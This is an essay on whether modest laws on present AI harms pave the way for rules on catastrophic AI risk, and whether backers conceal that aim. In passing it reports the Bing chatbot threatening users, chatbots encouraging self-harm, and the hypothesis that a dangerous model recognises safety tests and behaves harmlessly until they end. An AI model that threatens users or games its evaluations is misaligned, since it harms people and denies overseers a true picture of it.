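# Regulating present AI harms as a route to governing catastrophic risk, and the criticism that this hides the real aim

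## What the strategy is and what its critics say

The incremental strategy in AI policy means passing modest rules on present AI systems partly to make stronger rules on more powerful systems possible later. Most of its supporters think that advanced AI could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and doubt that any legislature would act on that fear directly. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, recounts the usual reasoning that a pause in AI development looked politically hopeless, so advocates should be "content with nudges in the right direction". Many supporters hope that small laws will widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians think they can support and still be taken seriously.

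Critics reply that the stated purpose of such laws is not the main reason their backers want them, that the backers understate or conceal that reason, and that lawmakers notice. How fair this hidden-aim criticism is depends a good deal on the bill and on what its backers told different audiences.

### The risks in question

Near-term harms are those that present AI systems already cause or soon could. Among these, chatbots that encourage self-harm have moved legislators most. In March 2026, the US privacy group EPIC (2026) counted at least seven families who had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to the chatbot. The legal study *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) sorts AI harms into six categories: disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Most of these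 harms are near-term, though "security threats" could cover anything from email fraud to an attack on a power grid.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or vast damage. A standard example is a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, describes such disasters as killing hundreds to millions of people. Several US bills set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

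Extinction risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which AI kills everyone or nearly everyone. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included a member of Congress and several technology executives. Most people who fear extinction from AI have in mind superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every mental task. In the usual hypothetical example, an AI system improves its own design, the improved version does the same, and after enough rounds people can no longer understand or stop it.

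Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their time, such as the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. The same model can flatter a lonely teenager and answer questions about pathogens, so a rule that applies to its developer can affect both near-term harms and catastrophic risk.

### Three forms of the strategy

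Some supporters back a law that covers only near-term harms and regard it as a first step. In late 2025 Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argued that popular measures to protect children might "lay the groundwork for wider action". Transformer is an AI news outlet funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism. One of the article's examples was California's AB 1064, which in its original version would have required AI developers to put their products through a safety audit. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, the children's group that lobbied for the bill, compared this to crash-testing a car seat. Similar tests, applied broadly, might also catch a model that can help build weapons. Leicht made the case more bluntly in *AI & Child Safety*, after a teenager's suicide in which ChatGPT had allegedly played a part.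 He warned lawmakers against settling for age limits and urged them to use the moment for wider rules on frontier AI.

Other supporters prefer bills that cover both near-term harms and catastrophic risk. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* found such bills in at least four states in 2026. If a third of a chamber cares about chatbots and children and another third cares about catastrophe, neither group can pass its own bill, but together they have a majority. There is also a policy case for combining the two issues. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, listed measures that should appeal to both groups for their own reasons, including independent audits, a public system for tracking AI incidents, more technical staff in government and clear liability for damage. The two groups may not work together,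 however, because some opponents of the AI industry regard talk of existential risk as part of the industry's hype, as Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* points out.

Another form of the strategy is a bill on catastrophic risk that requires little and describes the danger mildly. The best-known case is California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a Berkeley nonprofit), writes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that the bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had friends among the drafters and advised them to say much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction.

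These bills all tend to contain a transparency duty, which is a legal requirement to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessments or report incidents, without a ban on any model. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) supported one such bill in Utah largely because it would have created no new agency, no control over technical design and no private right to sue.

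### From lying to saying so

Critics often run together four things that backers of a bill might do.

An advocate who supports a chatbot bill to reduce the risk of extinction might lie about that motive, telling a legislator who asks that the bill has nothing to do with extinction. Critics who accuse backers of concealment seldom cite such a case. Even *The AI Safety Racket*, an attack on the Utah bill in the partisan newsletter The Dossier, alleges undisclosed funders and misleading framing but quotes no backer making a false denial.

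A backer of such regulation might not mention its real aim. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, a 2023 forum post, describes people who propose rules because they expect them to reduce extinction risk "but don't present the regulations as motivated by x-risk". They hope to slow AI development a little, build legal frameworks for later use and get to know policymakers. The post calls this dishonest, although its author has since added a note saying that it no longer fully represents their views. Soares gives the example of someone who lies awake worrying about superintelligence but tells people at dinner only that terrorists should not get bioweapons from AI. He objects equally to a speaker who calls disaster "unlikely but extreme" while privately thinking it quite likely. This seems worse than an omission because it misstates the speaker's own estimate. It is also a particular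 temptation for backers of a mild catastrophic-risk bill, who discuss the risk openly but can understate it.

A backer might sincerely hold both aims and stress the more popular one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House pressures Utah to drop kids AI safety bill* put children in the headline and mentioned whistleblowers and cybersecurity in the text. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, written from inside the movement, defends this kind of emphasis. It supports continued work on catastrophic risk but argues that extinction is the wrong frame for building public pressure.

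Or a backer might openly call a bill a first step. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that extinction is his primary concern and that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Soares does not object to cooperation in which an advocate tells a senator what they believe, accepts that the senator disagrees, and offers to work together where their interests overlap.

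The criticism that this strategy hides its real aim applies to backers who lie about that aim or leave it out. It applies to backers who merely stress a more popular aim only if the popular aim is a pretext. A rough test is whether they would still want the bill if the legislature removed everything that didn't serve the popular aim. The criticism doesn't apply to someone who says openly that the bill is a first step, though opponents may still object on policy grounds to where the steps lead.

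In practice, it is harder to tell whether a backer is hiding an aim. A backer may state the aim in an AI newsletter but not mention it when meeting a committee member who has never read one. Backers of the same bill can also have different aims. Weiss wanted AB 1064 for the sake of children, whatever others hoped it might lead to, so a charge of concealment can be checked only if it names a person or group.

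### Who makes the criticism

Critics who fear extinction and want advocates to say so plainly share a goal with the people they criticize. The most prominent are Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute, through their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argues in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, that hiding this fear behind concerns about job loss or bioterrorism is dishonest and likely to backfire.

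Opponents of regulation see a disguised agenda, though they disagree about whose it is. The Dossier called the child-safety framing in Utah "window dressing" for a network of effective altruists. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, blamed a company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it should restrain, so the hidden motive Sacks alleged is profit. The libertarian magazine Reason inferred the agenda by association, treating SB 1047 together with a federal proposal from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, as a sign of how far "doomers" would go. By September 2026, senior officials had taken up the theme. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*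 (Forlini, 2026) described attacks on effective altruism as a way for President Trump and other opponents of regulation to discredit worry about AI in general. That motive is a reason to check the accusations, though some of them may still be true.

Campaigners on present harms have an older complaint, that attention to improbable disasters takes money and talent away from harms that people, often the poorest, already suffer. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls this the distraction argument. Members of Congress made a similar objection to SB 1047 in a letter quoted by The Nation (2024), saying that it favored "hypothetical existential risks" over misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further and suspects AI executives of raising the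 alarm to escape rules on present products. His evidence is mainly that European leaders took up the language of extinction in 2023 and softened their AI law afterward. That timing is suggestive but doesn't show that there was a plan. His employer, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, is more measured in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making them the sole focus.

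These campaigners also fear being used, with some reason. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relayed a report that members of a child-safety coalition in California had not known about OpenAI's funding, and that finding out gave one nonprofit leader "a very grimy feeling". EPIC and its allies said that OpenAI's ballot measure, supposedly for children, was meant to protect the company. On the right, The Daily Signal's *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage* asked whether Republican leaders in Congress were offering child-safety bills to win support for deregulation. The suspected aim was not to prevent a catastrophe in any of these cases. The cases explain why a parents' group might distrust a new ally, but they are little evidence of whether advocates worried about extinction deserve that distrust.

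Humans First, a conservative group that the Center for AI Safety helped start and lent money to, is a closer case. In July 2026 it joined a protest against a data center in New Jersey. None of the protesters interviewed for Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* seemed to know much about the group beyond its name. They did not seem to mind, because they wanted to stop the data center and the group was helping.

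No single change of wording would satisfy all these critics. If a bill named extinction in its first line, Soares would be pleased, but opponents of regulation would still oppose the same duties, and campaigners on present harms would see more of what they already object to.

### How a US bill becomes law

A bill in Congress or a state legislature normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text, approve it or let it die. If the committee approves the bill, the full chamber votes on it. A second chamber must then pass the same text (except in Nebraska, which has only one), and the president or governor signs or vetoes the bill. Legislators can override a veto, but usually need two-thirds of the votes.

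AI bills have failed at several stages. Utah's combined bill, HB 286, won unanimous support in committee, according to PYMNTS, but never reached a floor vote. A chatbot bill in the same session, HB 438, passed the Utah House 68 to 1 but fell three votes short in the Senate, as KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* reports. California's legislature passed AB 1064, but the governor vetoed it. New York's governor did sign the RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers, in December 2025.

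Because a bill must pass through so many stages, it can fail if just one committee chair or governor comes to suspect its backers' motives. Bills also get weaker as they move through the legislature. Soares says the first drafts of SB 1047 had "the faintest of teeth" and the legislature removed them, and Weiss calls the final AB 1064 "watered-down". So a mild law is weak evidence that its backers asked for something mild.

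State bills also face the obstacle of preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. After failing to get a moratorium on state AI laws through Congress in 2025, Trump signed an order against such laws that December. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge them but made an exception for "child safety protections", according to Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). That exception gives anyone drafting a state AI bill a practical reason to include protections for children, even if the drafter worries more about other harms. The White House opposed HB 286 despite the exception, in a one-line letter that called the bill "unfixable" and did not explain why.

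### Three questions for the evidence

Arguments about the incremental strategy tend to slide between three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

1. Do small rules lead to larger ones? A modest law might build support and expertise for the next, or let politicians feel that they have dealt with the matter. Even where a stronger law did follow, growing public concern could have produced both.

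2. Do lawmakers punish a hidden aim? They might fail to notice it, or notice and vote for the bill anyway because they like what it does. Official reasons for killing a bill are often as uninformative as the letter to Utah.

3. Does stating the aim openly do better? Proof that concealment fails would not be enough here, because a legislature could reject the candid bill too.

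## Why small rules might lead to stronger ones

A modest AI law could make a stronger one more likely in several ways. It might expose a danger that nobody outside the companies knew about, or give an agency the staff and experience to enforce something tougher. It might also provide definitions for a later law to tighten, change what politicians consider normal to vote for, or bring in allies who care about present harms. A bill can do well in one of these ways and badly in another. Regulators could learn a great deal from incident reports that don't win over any legislators, but almost nothing from a popular law on children's chatbots that wins many votes.

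### Bringing dangers to light

The case for starting with disclosure rests on a distinction between two types of regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. If nobody knows how dangerous a model is, that may be a reason to hold off on banning it, but it is also a reason to quickly adopt rules that make developers investigate and report.

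The three computer scientists were answering politicians and researchers who wanted firmer evidence before regulating, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who gave this as a reason for vetoing SB 1047. They replied that the companies hold much of the evidence and have little reason to share it. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its release in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because a plaintiff can later show the memo to a jury. A legal duty to document risks prevents companies from following that advice. Once every large developer has to describe its precautions, courts and the public can compare them and see which companies are careless.

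Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, records of computing power, written shutdown procedures, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. None of these bans a model or depends on agreement about which AI risk matters most. In February 2025, they counted one of the 15 as fully met in the United States, which had a government institute for AI. California and New York have since passed transparency laws.

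A rule requiring developers to test their models and report the results could lead to a stronger law if a test found something alarming, or if an employee reported something the tests missed. Officials and journalists would hear about it, and legislators who had dismissed the danger as hypothetical would have a real case to consider. Some people who want a ban on superintelligence put much of their hope in a "warning shot", an AI incident frightening enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. Disclosure rules make it more likely that anyone outside the company would learn of one.

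Revelations about AI companies have moved legislators at least once. In May 2024, OpenAI faced a backlash for pressing departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. According to Lawfare, the episode helped build support for the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress with backers in both parties. No US law had forced the disclosure, however, so the case is weak evidence of what mandatory reports would do. Congress had still not passed the bill in April 2026, when Winter and Bullock (2026) urged it to do so in *Radical Optionality*. They pointed out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in software, and that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have broken no law. An employee who warned about such a release could not rely on a statute that protects only reports of lawbreaking.

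The path can fail at the first step. A model capable of killing everyone might well recognize a test and behave harmlessly until it was over. Developers can train a model to pass the tests the law specifies. Incident reports help only if a serious incident happens, someone notices it, and there is still time to respond. And if the law holds companies to their own safety plans, they have a reason to write plans that promise very little. There is little track record to weigh against these worries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency requirements would affect companies' practices or the risks.

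Opponents of regulation call this path a slippery slope. Casper and colleagues concede that regulation tends to expand over time, but they argue that if reports of AI risk eventually lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers. This also answers the hidden-aim criticism fairly well. An advocate can tell a legislator, "I think these reports will alarm you, and if they don't, you needn't do anything more", without making the bill less appealing.

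### Building an agency that can do the job

A government that passes a strict AI law needs people able to enforce it. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate later. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure ways to handle company secrets and drafting flexible legal powers all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late.

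Small rules build this ability through practice. If companies must send confidential reports, some office has to receive them, keep them safe and employ people who can understand them. After a few years those people know what an ordinary safety test looks like and can spot a strange one. The Biden administration proposed a rule like this, which would have required companies to report safety-test results and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. The government dropped the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

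But a government can build the ability to regulate without first passing a weak law. Bullock (2026), in a shorter statement of the argument, cites the early successes of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart. Britain set up the institute without passing an AI statute. Weak laws are also less likely to build this ability in US states, whose bills make up much of the country's incremental strategy. Winter and Bullock think state governments generally lack the capacity to handle detailed confidential reports and would do better to make companies publish less sensitive information. A state transparency law may therefore produce useful documents without creating a regulator that could enforce stricter rules.

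Winter and Bullock do not want the stronger law that many supporters of the incremental strategy have in mind. They think a treaty against frontier AI development would be a bad idea, and they reject licensing that would require developers to prove safety first. They want governments to have the power to act but would be happy if they never needed it. They still invite people who favor a ban to support the same reporting rules while campaigning for more. So some backers of a bill can hope to use the new agency soon, while others hope it is never needed. Libertarians worry that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected officials can supervise it and that reporting duties are hard to abuse, though they admit they cannot rule abuse out.

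Governments may have limited time to build such an agency. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that they may later want to restrain AI but no longer be able to. Advanced chips may spread too widely to track, better algorithms may reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a company may release a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Because no one knows when it will be too late, the paper recommends cheap steps now. This is a reason to act early, but it supports some small rules more than others. A register of large computing clusters would help a government that later wanted to limit training, while a duty to publish a safety plan would not stop chips from spreading.

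### Definitions a later law can tighten

The first law on a subject has to settle who it covers, what they must do and who enforces it. Arbel, Tokson and Lin point out in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that later legislators can then change one part instead of starting from nothing. Suppose a statute makes developers of frontier models publish a safety plan. One amendment could require an outside auditor to check the plan, and another could let the state block a release if the plan fails the audit. The definition of a frontier model and the office that applies it would already exist.

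But a definition can go out of date before anyone builds on it. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The final run is only part of what a model costs, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap. Winter and Bullock conclude that the threshold would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025, and correcting it would have taken a new bill. They would let an agency set and update the definition. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had something closer to this. The fixed sum was probably added to reassure startups that the law would not reach them, a concession that may have helped the bill pass but made it a worse basis for later rules.

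California's later law, SB 53, uses computing power for its main threshold, and Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* likewise argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps the definition current. A first law can help lawmakers write the next one, but it can also commit them to early choices that are mistaken and hard to undo. The EU AI Act, for example, attaches some duties to models rather than to the companies that make them, which has left developers unsure when a modified model counts as a new one.

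### Changing what politicians expect

Supporters of the incremental strategy also hope that passing one AI law will make legislators less afraid to pass the next. For example, legislators might pass a transparency bill despite warnings that it will drive companies out of the state, and then see the companies stay. When a stronger bill arrives, its sponsor can point to that outcome. Colleagues who voted for the first bill also have a record to defend, and may have a staff member who knows the subject. Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a larger one, with mixed results.

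Climate policy offers evidence on a larger scale. In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, Pahle, Flachsland and colleagues argue from the experience of Germany and California that early policies can remove the barriers to stricter ones. A subsidy for solar power, for example, makes clean energy cheaper and creates companies that will lobby for more. In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) checked whether countries had followed this pattern. They scored each of the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters from 0 to 48 by counting how many of eight types of climate policy it had in each of six sectors. Countries that put a price on carbon did so after adopting all or almost all of the other types. In the year they adopted it, they had significantly higher scores than countries that had not. Among the countries that priced carbon, those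 with higher scores also tended to set a higher price.

This is encouraging for the incremental strategy, but it doesn't show that the weaker policies caused the stronger one. Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that a government already planning a carbon price may pass subsidies first to soften its effects. A country with little opposition to climate policy will also find both steps easier. By the end of 2020, about 40 countries had a national carbon price and about 150 did not. Many of the 150 presumably had weaker climate policies that had not yet led to one.

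The comparison with AI has two further problems, speed and mechanism. The move from other policies to carbon pricing took between 5 and 18 years on average, while Winter and Bullock base their case on a real possibility that AI will be as transformative as the industrial revolution within ten years. Solar subsidies also made it cheaper to give up coal, whereas a duty to publish a safety plan does not make it cheaper to give up building more powerful models. Requiring independent audits may be the nearest equivalent to the subsidies because, unlike most transparency duties, it would give auditing firms a commercial interest in stricter standards.

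### Allies who want the same rule

The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin make the fullest case that near-term harms and catastrophic risk call for much the same regulation. A company that used to prefer men may teach a hiring system to do the same by training it on past decisions. A rule on how employers use the finished system applies only after training has introduced the bias. Dangerous abilities and goals can also arise in training, long before anyone deploys the model. Arbel and colleagues therefore want oversight of a system's design, the objectives its developers set, training, testing and deployment. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024), a shorter version of their argument, adds the changes that developers make after release.

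One of their examples is an accident at OpenAI. Engineers reversed a sign in the code that rewarded a language model, and while they slept, training pushed the model toward the outputs that human raters liked least. Since the raters had given very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model learned to produce nothing else. The result was embarrassing but harmless. The same mistake might cause harm in a far more capable system, and a rule requiring checks during training would apply to both systems. Another example is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A test for racist output can also show how easily a user can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it will reveal.

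Arbel and colleagues think that efforts to address present harms and extinction risk also help each other politically. People who worry about extinction bring attention and money to regulation, and may support measures on discrimination or privacy that they would otherwise have ignored. Present harms give lawmakers a reason to act now. Arbel and colleagues argue that a political culture that recognizes one type of AI risk is more likely to recognize another. They compare this to climate change, where people who notice its effects tend to become more concerned about the problem as a whole.

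The climate comparison gives the argument less support than it needs. It concerns people who experience a harm, and a law that reduced the harm might leave those people less concerned. The proposed licensing regime, under which a company would need approval before developing a new system, is also much bigger than most bills in the incremental strategy. Licensing would clearly help with catastrophic risk, but that doesn't mean a ban on undisclosed deepfakes in political advertising would. Its proponents accept that some worthwhile laws would address only immediate harms, so the overlap has to be shown for each rule.

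### Child safety as the first step

Supporters have most hope of such an overlap on child safety, because it attracts the most votes. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor in 2026 that it was "the one place" where the parties strongly agreed. Transformer cited a poll in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology industry. Weiss, of Common Sense Media, told the outlet that concern for children was why people in AI policy were discussing safety at all, instead of how to win the race against China.

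A rule like the safety audit in the original AB 1064 is the hoped-for first step. To comply, companies need testers, written standards and someone with the authority to delay a launch. A later law could require the testers to check for loss of human control as well. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's use of technology at the London School of Economics, favors rules on how companies design their products over rules on particular harms, partly because design rules can cover risks nobody has thought of yet. She also notes that adults are just as open as children to manipulation by a flattering chatbot.

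A law that only keeps children out has none of these effects. Leicht argues that age checks have failed on every kind of website that has tried them. Children lie about their age, borrow a parent's account or move to worse services. When Britain's Online Safety Act took effect, downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose sharply. He thinks age checks instead shift blame, because after the next tragedy the company can say that its system worked and that the child or the parents got around it.

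Leicht's larger objection is political. He argues that public anger about a teenager's death gives legislators a rare chance to regulate AI, and that a narrow law uses it up. The visible cases become rarer or easier to blame on someone else, so the pressure fades while the wider problem of highly persuasive AI systems remains. Companies have an interest in this outcome, and he predicted that they would support narrow rules. OpenAI has since backed some age restrictions, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress consider requiring age checks.

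Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2024, has a different worry, which would apply even if public anger lasted. He told Transformer that he was glad policymakers were taking child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Such laws could place conflicting demands on companies and still leave gaps. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing for frontier companies, covering risks to children among others.

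The anger may not be running out. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, says in Hyperdimensional's *On AI and Children* that state legislators introduced dozens of AI child-safety bills in 2025 and would probably introduce well over a hundred in 2026. The first narrow measures therefore did not end legislators' interest, which is some evidence against Leicht's fear, though more bills about children are not a step toward governing frontier models. Ball suspects that some campaigners use child safety as a way into a broader war on AI. He thinks a simple law on age checks, content limits for minors and parental controls would be about right, and Leicht fears that legislators will also decide to stop there.

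### Taking the bill on offer

Salib defends modest laws without relying on any of these mechanisms. In June 2025 he answered legal commentators, including Ball, who agreed that AI could cause a disaster but opposed bills meant to prevent one. They had objected that New York's RAISE Act, or SB 1047 before it, was vaguely worded, that the state lacked the resources to enforce it, and that a federal law would be better. Salib replied that nearly every law has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He argued that anyone who rejects a bill for such faults should be able to describe a better one and give some reason to expect it. He saw no prospect of federal action under Trump, and thought the average AI proposal in Congress was much worse than New York's bill.

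Salib also thought delay was risky, because language models had gone from curiosities to elite programmers in four years. He argued that the first state law aimed at catastrophic AI risk could not create a patchwork because no state yet had one, but that premise is out of date now that California and New York both have such laws.

Salib's argument works best against people who want a similar law with better drafting. It is less useful to an advocate who wants governments to ban superintelligence, because better drafting would not turn a duty to publish safety plans into a ban. That advocate needs to know whether working for the weaker law helps or hinders the stronger one. Salib, who describes himself as skeptical of AI regulation in general, doesn't try to answer that question.

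### What a weak law can cost

One drawback of working on small rules is that it takes time away from stronger ones. An organization with three lobbyists cannot have them all working on a transparency bill and a treaty at the same time. If only the treaty would prevent extinction, and superintelligence may be a few years away, losing months to the smaller bill is a serious setback. This drawback nearly disappears when a group merely signs a letter of support for a bill that someone else is promoting and that doesn't compete with anything stronger. Even then, the group may confuse people who thought it wanted a global halt.

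A second drawback is regulation fatigue, in which lawmakers who have passed one AI law see no need for another. The best evidence that something like this can happen comes again from climate policy. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. When the tax was the only option, 70.3% supported it. When other participants could also choose a "nudge", a mild measure that signs households up for green electricity unless they opt out, far fewer wanted the tax, alone or with the nudge. The abstract reports that the nudge reduced support for the tax across six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking. The proposed explanation is that an easy measure gives people false hope of solving the problem without paying for it.

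These were choices in a survey, and a legislature facing lobbyists and limited time may behave differently. The experiments also tested the effect of offering a weak option alongside a strong one, which may differ from the effect of having passed the weak one years earlier. Still, the results undercut Arbel and colleagues' claim that there is no reason to think action on one type of risk will impede action on another.

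When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, it no longer reduced support for the tax, and people liked the nudge no less, Carnegie Mellon University reported. If legislators react in the same way, backers of a mild AI bill should say plainly that it will not prevent a catastrophe. That would be more honest than describing the bill as the solution, would not lose votes for it, and would make it less likely to block a stronger one.

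Weak laws have other drawbacks, which seem smaller. They may slow useful technology a little, though Winter and Bullock expect the effect of reporting rules to be negligible. AI executives have suggested that laws could get in the way of better safety practices that companies would adopt themselves. That would be a serious objection if companies could be relied on to do so.

### A worked comparison

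An invented example shows how these considerations trade off. A strong law is worth 100 units of whatever its supporters value, and it has a 10% chance of passing if they do nothing. They could spend the year on a weak law that is worth 1 unit in itself and would raise the strong law's chance to 12%. The extra two percentage points are worth 2 units, so the weak law is worth 3 in all. The same effort spent directly on the strong law would raise its chance by 4 points, which is worth 4 units, so on these figures they should work on the strong law.

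In general, the weak law is the better choice when

100 × *w* + *d* > 100 × *s*

where *w* is the chance that the weak law adds to the strong one, *d* is the weak law's own value, and *s* is the chance that direct effort adds. The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Weak law | Direct effort | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 | Direct effort |
| Weak law raises the chance to 14% | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 | Weak law |
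| Weak law is worth 3 in itself | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4 | Weak law |
| Direct effort adds only 2 points | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 | Weak law |
| Weak law lowers the chance to 9% | −1 + 1 = 0 | 4 | Direct effort |

With the other numbers held fixed, the weak law becomes the better choice if it adds more than 3 points to the strong law's chance, if it is worth more than 2 in itself, or if direct effort adds less than 3 points. Nobody can measure a law's prospects that precisely. Two advocates who agree about the danger of AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions, one because she expects incident reports to shock Congress and the other because the carbon tax experiments make him doubt that a weak law helps pass a strong one. Someone who also cares a great deal about chatbots and self-harm will value the weak law more for its own sake, and may reasonably choose it even while doubting that it will lead to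 a stronger one.

The example also assumes that the two campaigns need equal effort. If the weak law took only a quarter of the year, and results rose in proportion to effort, supporters could pass it and spend the rest of the year on the strong law, for a total of 3 + 3 = 6, more than either campaign would achieve alone. This is the best argument for why groups that mainly want a ban should help with a modest bill when doing so takes little effort. But the weak law is worth 3 only if it passes. If it has an even chance, its expected value falls to 1.5, and modest bills do fail, as Utah's HB 286 did.

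## The case that hiding or shrinking the aim backfires

Comparing a weak law with direct effort on a strong one leaves out whether lawmakers trust the advocates. A legislator who thinks a bill's backers are hiding something may reject the bill and distrust them when they return with a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have already seen this kind of thing happen. In the online supplement to their book, they argue that talking to officials about smaller problems instead of superintelligence is dishonest, that people notice, and that it is probably unnecessary. They also argue that solving the smaller problems would not stop superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to work up to the real subject. They claim no expertise in politics.

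### Whether people notice

Even a skilled liar could lose credibility by exaggerating a present harm. Suppose an advocate thinks deepfakes are a minor problem but has to present them as a major one. Her reasons for thinking they are minor will also weaken her arguments, and a careful listener may decide that she is confused or holding something back. Either way, he has less reason to consult her again.

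Advocates who choose a topic for its appeal may also know too little about it. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* (Mikhail Samin, 2023) describes an advocacy group whose web page claimed that criminals would more likely than not use AI to hack practically everything and shut down the internet. Samin, who is not a cybersecurity expert, thought that an expert would reject this story even if such powerful AI existed, because software companies could use the same AI to fix their flaws first and criminals would gain little from shutting down the internet. The group made some changes after he talked to them.

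The argument is weaker against an advocate who says only true things but leaves out the most important one. A biologist can explain accurately how an AI model might help someone make a virus, and nothing in her account will sound wrong. People also don't always punish the dishonesty they detect. Researchers Huppert and Levine have a framework, described by the University of Chicago's Booth business school, for when people value dishonesty in a leader. One reply to Samin's post called it unrealistic to expect much damage from keeping quiet about extinction, because people in public life often say things out of loyalty to their side. A legislator who meets lobbyists every day may assume they all have unstated reasons.

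### Whether the safer topics are needed

Yudkowsky and Soares report that frank conversations about superintelligence go far better than attempts to steer officials toward topics like deepfakes. Much of their evidence is private, such as a dinner at which an elected official turned out to be more worried than the advocates were willing to sound. The public evidence is the praise for their book, which Soares describes in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one said there was no time, and one gave a qualified statement. That was Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center. He was skeptical that AI would cause extinction but wanted prudent steps against the worst case.

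That is a good response from a small group the authors picked. It suggests that an advocate can get a serious hearing from a security official about extinction. It is weaker evidence about votes, since praising a book commits nobody to a policy. Most elected officials declined to comment publicly, although some praised the book in private.

In a comment on Soares's post, someone who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, described trying the indirect approach and giving it up. The commenter had expected people who joined over other grievances to come to care about extinction, much as people who go vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when PauseAI's material went out to a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up, and campaigns about copyright drew little attention. The commenter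 now wants extinction at the front of everything, including protests about current events. When PauseAI protested that Google DeepMind had broken its commitments from an AI summit in Seoul, the signs and speeches gave extinction as a major reason to care. One group's failure with artists may have had other causes, but it is a reported case of concern about present harms not leading to concern about extinction.

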